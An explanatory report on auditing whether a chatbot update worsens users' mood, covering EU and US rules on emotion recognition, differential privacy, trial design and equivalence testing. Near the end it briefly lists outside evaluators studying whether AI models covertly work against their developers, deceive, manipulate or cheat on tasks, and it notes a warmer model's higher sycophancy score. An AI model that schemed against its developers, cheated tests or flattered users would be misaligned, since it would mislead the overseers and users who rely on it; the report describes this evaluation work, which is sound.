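Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that infers emotion from how a person types uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the content of the text does not. An auditor who measured agitation by typing speed would therefore be using emotion recognition, while one who searched the same messages for signs of despair would not. Similarly, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on written transcripts of voice chats, which apparently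 would not count as emotion recognition, but analysing the users' tone of voice would.

The AI Act's duties for emotion recognition cover inferences from a pulse but not from typed text, so they don't apply to a company that labels millions of typed conversations as lonely or dependent. This distinction is odd, because a transcript usually reveals more than a pulse. The GDPR offers some protection, since it covers typed messages that reveal something about a person's health.

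An audit can still count as emotion recognition if it reports only averages. The European Commission's examples of emotion recognition include software that records players' faces so that a games company can improve its product, and call-centre software that analyses customers' voices for statistics. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate also counts, even if nobody else sees the result. Comparing the average heart rates of two groups would probably not count, as long as no software inferred anyone's emotions.

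The rules have started to apply at different times. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed the strictest requirements. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
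| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| "High-risk" requirements for permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. One banned use, according to the law firm CMS, is a call centre tracking its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. A company testing a chatbot on its own staff could ask them to rate their mood, but it probably couldn't use software to infer their emotions from their faces.

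It isn't certain that the ban covers mood as well as emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the official guidance on the ban doesn't distinguish between the two. The Commission's later draft on high-risk systems suggests that both count, because it interprets "emotions" broadly and includes a smartwatch "mood monitor" as an example.

The duty to tell people applies whether the software analyses their emotions live or from a recording. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that people must be told about the system no later than their first exposure to it. For example, a game could show a pop-up before it starts, telling the player that it records their face to capture their emotions. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give a reason, though data protection law does. An unlawful use remains unlawful even if people are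 told about it.

A company in the EU that built the hidden sensing from Wei and colleagues' experiment into a commercial chatbot would almost certainly break this rule. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used only for scientific research, but a paid audit of a commercial product may not qualify. An auditor who uses emotion recognition should give the same notice to users of both versions, because knowing about the sensors may affect their mood.

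### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend largely on the state. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers mental health, including conclusions about health that a company draws from other data, so it could cover software that infers depression from ordinary chats. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than the service a user asked for requires, and users can sue. The law largely exempts public-interest research that an ethics board has approved and oversees, which helps a university auditor more than a company's own analysts.

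In 2025 Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. Unlike the EU's definition, this rule doesn't depend on biometric data, so it can cover text. It doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots that aren't presented as therapy. Illinois's older biometric privacy law protects fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, but not heart rate.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots comes close to requiring companies to infer users' mood from their messages. Operators must have a procedure for referring users to crisis services when those users express suicidal thoughts, and they can hardly follow it without checking messages. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information.

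### Keeping raw data out of reach

The simplest technical safeguard is to calculate scores on the user's own device. A phone can reduce the 900 heart-rate readings from a 15-minute chat to one average and send only that. A small language model on the phone could label a conversation and send the label instead of the text. But an auditor who later finds a mistake in the formula can't recalculate the scores, and she has to make sure every phone uses the same version of the software.

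Software can label messages already on a company's servers without any employee reading them. OpenAI's researchers did this in their study of ChatGPT and kept only the labels. But they linked the labels to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time, and linked survey answers in the same way. A record that an account had lonely conversations on eleven nights in November is sensitive even without the text of the conversations.

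No one can correct a classifier's label without reading the conversation it describes. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples, which may not have included the slang, sarcasm or mixed languages found in real users' messages. Volunteers can donate conversations for people to read and label.

Donation gives people more control, because they can look through their chat history and remove anything they want to keep private. These deletions also make the sample less representative. If users delete their most distressing conversations, the chatbot's effects will look milder than they are. Donors can't consent for the friends and relatives they have written about, so researchers should remove names and other identifying details before anyone reads the text.

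### Adding noise to protect each person

Even averages can reveal what one person answered. Suppose an auditor publishes an average mood of 60.0 for 50 users, and then publishes 60.4 for the 49 who remain after Anna withdraws. Anyone who sees both figures can work out that Anna's rating was about 40:

50 × 60.0 − 49 × 60.4 = 40.4.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. It requires that no published result be much more likely with one answer from Anna than with another. For any two ratings a and b that she might have given,

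P(result if Anna answered a) ≤ e^ε × P(result if Anna answered b).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect better. With ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If a colleague thought Anna was equally likely to have answered 20 or 80, he could be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the published result.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation (SD) is √2 times the most that one person could change the result, divided by ε. In an average of 1,000 ratings from 0 to 100, one person can change the result by at most 100/1,000, or 0.1 points. With ε = 1, the noise therefore has an SD of

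√2 × 0.1 = 0.14 points.

This is the central version, in which the auditor collects the true ratings and adds noise once, to the average. In the local version, each phone adds noise before it sends the rating, so the auditor never sees a true answer. One person can change her own rating by up to 100 points, so the noise in each rating has an SD of √2 × 100, or 141 points. A true rating of 60 could easily arrive as 190 or −70. Averaging 1,000 such ratings reduces the noise to

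141 / √1,000 = 4.5 points.

That is larger than the 2.5-point effect an auditor might look for. The table shows how this affects a comparison between two versions of a chatbot if users' true ratings have an SD of 20 points.

| | No added noise | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the average of 1,000 ratings (SD) | 0 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Margin of error for the difference between two groups of 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
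| People per group for an 80% chance of detecting 2.5 points | 1,000 | 1,050 | 51,000 |

Central noise, which is added to the results before publication, barely reduces their accuracy here, but users have to trust the auditor with their true ratings. It protects them from readers of the published results, but not from a hacker or a court order. The auditor can reduce those risks by deleting the individual ratings once she has finished checking the analysis. Local noise, which is added to each rating before the auditor receives it, protects users even from her, but only an audit with tens of thousands of participants could use it and still get accurate results.

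In the central version, an auditor who publishes many results about the same people has to add more noise to each one to keep the same overall protection, because every result reveals a little more. To keep the total at ε = 1 across 20 averages, she could give each an ε of 0.05. The noise in each average of 1,000 people would then have an SD of 2.8 points, again larger than the effect. An average of only 50 people needs that much noise even at ε = 1. This is a problem for an audit because the users most at risk may be a small group. The auditor should decide in advance which few results matter most.

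Timed ratings don't have to increase the privacy loss. If the auditor first averages each user's 224 ratings, that user contributes one number between 0 and 100, and the noise in the overall average is the same as if each user had given only one rating. Publishing a separate average for every hour of the day would cause much more privacy loss.

### What researchers lose without the conversations

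Fréget and colleagues collected no conversations in the French trial, so they can't say what participants discussed or how the AI replied. This makes it harder to explain why people assigned to daily personal conversations ended up lonelier.

For example, they suggested in their plan that an AI tool might reinforce grievances by siding with users in their conflicts. Transcripts could show how often that happened. Without them, researchers would have to ask participants whether the AI had taken their side, and people in the middle of a quarrel may not judge that accurately.

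In the MIT-OpenAI trial, by contrast, researchers could analyse the content of 31,857 conversations. But people may confide less when they know that researchers have access to their messages, which would make the conversations in the trial more guarded. The French participants didn't have this reason to hold back, so their privacy probably made their trial more realistic in this respect.

A large trial could get some of both benefits by inviting a random tenth of its participants to share their transcripts. If the trial had 10,000 participants and assigned half of them to use a chatbot, about 500 people in the chatbot group would be invited. If mood or loneliness changed differently in the invited participants than in the others, that would be evidence that the request itself had affected people.

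## Designing an audit that compares two versions of a chatbot

Suppose a company is about to replace its chatbot, and an outside auditor has to find out whether the new version leaves users in a worse mood than the old one. She can recruit about 2,000 people and follow them for a month. She has to settle the design before she sees any results, because otherwise she or the company could pick whichever analysis gives the answer they want.

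### Choosing the users

The auditor invites a random sample of the chatbot's account holders, because the question is about its users. Kirk and colleagues recruited British adults for the Oxford-AISI trial from Prolific, an online panel, and matched them to the census on age, gender and race. That suits a question about adults in general, but many of those adults might never use this particular chatbot. Some account holders will refuse the invitation. The auditor can check the company's logs for how much each invited person used the chatbot beforehand. If light users refuse more often, she can give more weight to the light users who accept.

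A random sample will include few people who regularly confide in the chatbot, so she recruits 1,500 users at random and another 500 who often had emotional conversations with it in the month before the study. She uses the random sample to answer the main question and the other 500 to get a less precise estimate for the people with the most at stake. With 250 of those 500 in each group, she has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points on a 100-point mood scale.

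### Hiding the version

A computer assigns half of each sample to the old version and half to the new one, and users keep their version for four weeks. Switching each user between versions at random would need fewer people, but neither version's effects would have time to build up.

Regular users know how the old version behaves, and some dislike any change, so the auditor hides the version's name and tells everyone that their chatbot may or may not change during the study. At the end, she asks them to guess which version they had. Random guesses would be right about half the time. If 80% are right, users' opinions about updates may explain part of any difference in mood. The statistician also works blind, seeing the groups only as A and B until the main analysis is finished.

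### One primary outcome

If an auditor compares two versions with identical effects on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will differ significantly at the 5% level by luck. She therefore names one primary outcome in advance and bases the audit's main conclusion on that outcome alone.

The auditor has each user rate valence (how good or bad they feel) on a 0–100 slider, in a separate app, 20 minutes after they open their first conversation of the study. The user also gives a rating just before that conversation, and the computer assigns the chatbot version only after receiving it. The version therefore can't have influenced the earlier rating or the user's decision to chat, as it could in later conversations. The 20 minutes start when the user opens the conversation, so a version that keeps people talking doesn't delay the rating. A much longer wait would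 miss most of the effect, since moods induced in the laboratory usually fade within minutes.

However, a first conversation can't reveal harm that builds up, and a charming version may make its best impression on the first day. The auditor also sends prompts at random times in the first and last weeks, and gives questionnaires on loneliness and depression at the start and end. With about 40 prompts per person, the smallest difference in average mood she could detect is around 2 points. That would be a very large effect from a chatbot that people use for 20 minutes a day, so a null result from the prompts wouldn't be strong reassurance.

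### The analysis plan

The main analysis fits one equation:

later rating = a + b × earlier rating + d × version + error,

where version is 1 for the new one and 0 for the old one. The estimate of d is the audit's answer. Everyone counts in the group the computer assigned them to, however little they used the chatbot, and the equation leaves out how long they chatted, because the version may affect that. The plan also names the few subgroups the auditor will examine, such as people who were lonely at the start. She publishes it, with the code, before the first user joins.

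The plan also has to cover missing ratings. Suppose that 50 of the 750 randomly sampled people with the new version skip the later rating, and nobody with the old version does. If those 50 felt 30 points worse than the rest of their group, including them would lower the new version's average by 2 points. The auditor can't know how they felt, but she can report how much worse than the rest of their group they would need to have felt for the conclusion to change.

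### How many people

For an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference when ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, each group needs

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference² = 2 × 400 × 7.84 / 6.25 ≈ 1,000.

If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier one reduces the required sample size by 36%, to about 640 people per group.

This calculation assumes that the auditor wants to detect a difference. If she finds none, she can't conclude that the new version is harmless.

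### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose the company had run its own test with 100 people per group and found that mood was 2 points lower with the new version. The difference wouldn't be statistically significant, so the company could announce that it had found "no significant effect on mood", even though the data would also fit a fall of more than 5 points. If audits accept a non-significant result as reassurance, a company that spends less on its test is more likely to get one.

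Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two versions affect mood similarly. The auditor first sets the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter to the decision (here, 2.5 points). She then tests two claims, that the new version lowers mood by at least 2.5 points and that it raises mood by at least 2.5 points. If she can reject both, each at the 5% level, she can call the versions equivalent for this purpose. In practice, she checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2.5 and 2.5. Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described this procedure in 1987 for comparing drug products.

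If the versions really have the same effect, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires

2 × 400 × 0.64 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 6.25 ≈ 700

people per group. The random sample of 1,500 provides 750, which allows for a few missing ratings. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, the chance of passing falls to about 56%.

| People per group | New version minus old | 90% interval | What the auditor can conclude |
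|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | −5.7 to 1.7 | Nothing useful |
| 750 | −0.3 | −1.7 to 1.1 | Any difference is below 2.5 points |
| 750 | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.4 | Mood is worse, perhaps by more than 2.5 points |
| 750 | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.6 | Mood is worse by more than 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Mood is worse, but by less than 2.5 points |

Since the question is whether mood gets worse, the auditor could test only the lower limit, which would take about 510 people per group. But the upper limit is worth keeping because a large rise in mood might come from flattery. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model before the trial, moving it from the coldest setting to the warmest raised its average sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%.

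### Who sets the threshold

A company has an interest in a generous threshold, because almost any version would pass if only a fall of 10 points counted. Makers of generic drugs can't choose their own threshold, because the FDA usually requires the 90% confidence interval for the amount of drug absorbed to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's. No regulator seems to have set a similar limit for chatbots' effects on mood.

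The 2.5-point threshold used here is roughly the difference in mood between the warmer and colder versions in the Oxford-AISI trial. Someone who thinks that replacing a warm chatbot with a cold one would do real harm should want a lower threshold. Another way to set the threshold is to ask people in a pilot study when they notice feeling worse, and see how far their ratings have fallen by then. But that is too lenient for an average, because a fall that no individual would notice can still matter across millions of people. Stricter thresholds also require larger samples. Halving the threshold to 1.25 points would quadruple the sample to about 2,800 people per group.

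A panel that includes users and clinicians could set the threshold publicly before the audit, with the company giving evidence but not voting. The panel should also guard against gradual decline. If each new version is 2 points worse than the last but still passes, mood will be 10 points lower after five replacements. Statisticians call this problem "biocreep" in drug trials. The remedy is to keep one old version running and compare every new version with both it and the immediate predecessor.

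### What an average hides

If the new version lowered mood by 40 points in 2% of users and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.8 points, and the audit would have about a 65% chance of declaring the versions equivalent.

The auditor could also count the users whose mood fell by 30 points or more. But ratings vary so much that, if they follow a bell curve, about 47 in 1,000 users would show such a fall even with the old version. The new version would raise this to about 60 in 1,000, and she would need around 4,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

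Severe reactions, such as a suicidal crisis, may be rarer still. If their true rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 1,000 randomly chosen users has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 30,000 people among 10 million users. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 users without a case. The rule assumes that the auditor hears of every case. If she hears of only half, the limit for 1,000 users doubles to 0.6%.

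The Oxford-AISI trial gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. People used it only for technical problems. With 1,996 people in the main trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.15% for the rate of harm that would make someone press the button.

A button is less likely to catch harm that develops slowly. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who, week by week, became sadder when their conversations ended but liked the AI less, which they interpret as a sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, which means little by itself because 25% would show it if the two trends were independent and equally likely to go up or down. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern (one-sided p = 0.025).

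### Adding evidence on rare harm

The auditor can give participants a way to report problems to a person without going through the chatbot, and telephone people who drop out. She can also read complaints from users who aren't in the study. These reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about, but they can't show how common those harms are, and a frightening news story may prompt many reports at once.

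An auditor who wants to compare how many users show signs of suicidal intent in their conversations needs far more people than would volunteer for a study. Companies often release a new version to a random share of users first, and she can use that rollout to make the comparison. If 0.15% of users showed such signs each week, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT, detecting a doubling within a week would take about 16,000 users per group. She must check both versions with the same detection software, because a version with a better detector would look more dangerous. The company should tell users about the comparison and let them opt out.

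Researchers learn little from either method about people with severe depression or psychosis, who may react differently from other users. A study could recruit them deliberately, but the researchers would then be assigning some vulnerable people to a version that may hurt them. The argument for such a study is that these people already use the chatbot and will get the new version anyway, without anyone watching. That argument is persuasive only when nobody knows which version is safer. If early tests show that the new version encourages delusions, the company should fix it instead of measuring what it does to people with psychosis.

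Such a study needs a clinician on call, and participants should be able to return to the old version at any time without losing pay. People in an acute crisis need care and shouldn't take part. An independent board should see incidents as they happen and be able to stop the study. If nine of ten serious incidents occurred with the new version, the board should probably stop, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. These safeguards also bias the results. If a clinician phones everyone who reports a very low mood, both versions will look safer than they are in ordinary use.

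The problem is worse for children. OpenAI excluded people under 18 from both of its 2025 studies with MIT, and the Oxford-AISI trial enrolled only adults. An audit of teenagers would normally need their parents' consent, which may exclude those who hide their chatbot use at home. Even so, a company can't use results from adults to claim that a version is safe for teenagers.

### What the auditor needs from the company

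The auditor's own computer should randomly assign users to the two versions, so that the company can't steer its unhappiest users towards the old one. She also needs a log of which version answered each message and when. She doesn't need the text of the conversations for the main analysis, which makes it easier to protect users' privacy.

The company has to keep both versions unchanged for the four weeks, including the standing instructions to the model, the memory settings and the safety filters, because a change to any of them can change the chatbot's manner. The log can include a digital fingerprint of these files, which would differ if anyone altered them. If the company has to repair a dangerous fault, it should repair both versions and tell the auditor the date. It should also keep copies of both versions so that others can repeat the audit.

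The company may pay for the audit, but it must not be able to withhold the money once it sees the results, and the auditor must be free to publish whatever she finds. At the £12 an hour that the Oxford-AISI trial paid, three hours from each of 2,000 participants would cost £72,000.

### What outside evaluators examine now

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access than before. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Their published subjects are mostly about whether models might escape human control:

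| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models, including how much AI speeds up AI research |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during a large training run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
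| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

None of these subjects includes users' mood or wellbeing. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, but it concerns how well OpenAI's tests capture a model's behaviour, and a model can behave well in a test while its users feel worse. The areas OpenAI listed for its earlier outside testing of GPT-5, such as long-term autonomy and cybersecurity, didn't include effects on users either.

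The terms are still a useful precedent. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company didn't remove anything. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't block METR's reports under the October arrangement. It can still redact them, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they were free to state their main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers. That reason would hardly apply to a mood audit, because average mood ratings from 750 users don't reveal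 how to build a model.

OpenAI's terms would be a bigger problem for a mood auditor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. A version awaiting release is still an internal model, so if an audit found harm and the company abandoned the version, the public would never learn of the harm. The auditor could ask for the right to publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whether or not the company releases the version.

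Apollo Research has negotiated a better rule on redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed but cannot request a removal "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the access is narrow and excludes the company's internal messages. A mood audit depends less on those messages if the auditor controls the assignments and can verify the logs.

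Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert at assessing the capabilities of advanced models and who own no shares in the company. A mood audit needs evaluators who are just as independent, but who have run clinical trials and know how to respond to a participant in distress.

### What regulators ask companies to measure

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their companion chatbots' harmful effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry didn't set a standard for doing so.

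California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report the number of crisis referrals each year. The same report must describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which ZwillGen takes to mean that keyword searches won't be enough. The state will publish the figures.

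A count of referrals can't show which chatbot is safer, because it depends on the number of users and can also depend on how sensitive the software is. An operator with 500 referrals among a million users has a higher rate than one with 900 among three million. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would also have required figures on how often suicidal thoughts came up and regular outside audits of operators' systems. The audits, which legislators dropped before the bill became law, would have covered the handling of crises but not whether a chatbot lowers ordinary users' mood.

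China's rules cover emotional effects more broadly. In April 2026, five government agencies issued measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks the authorities had identified. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. Such a rule may help a provider find users in distress, but not determine whether its chatbot caused the distress.
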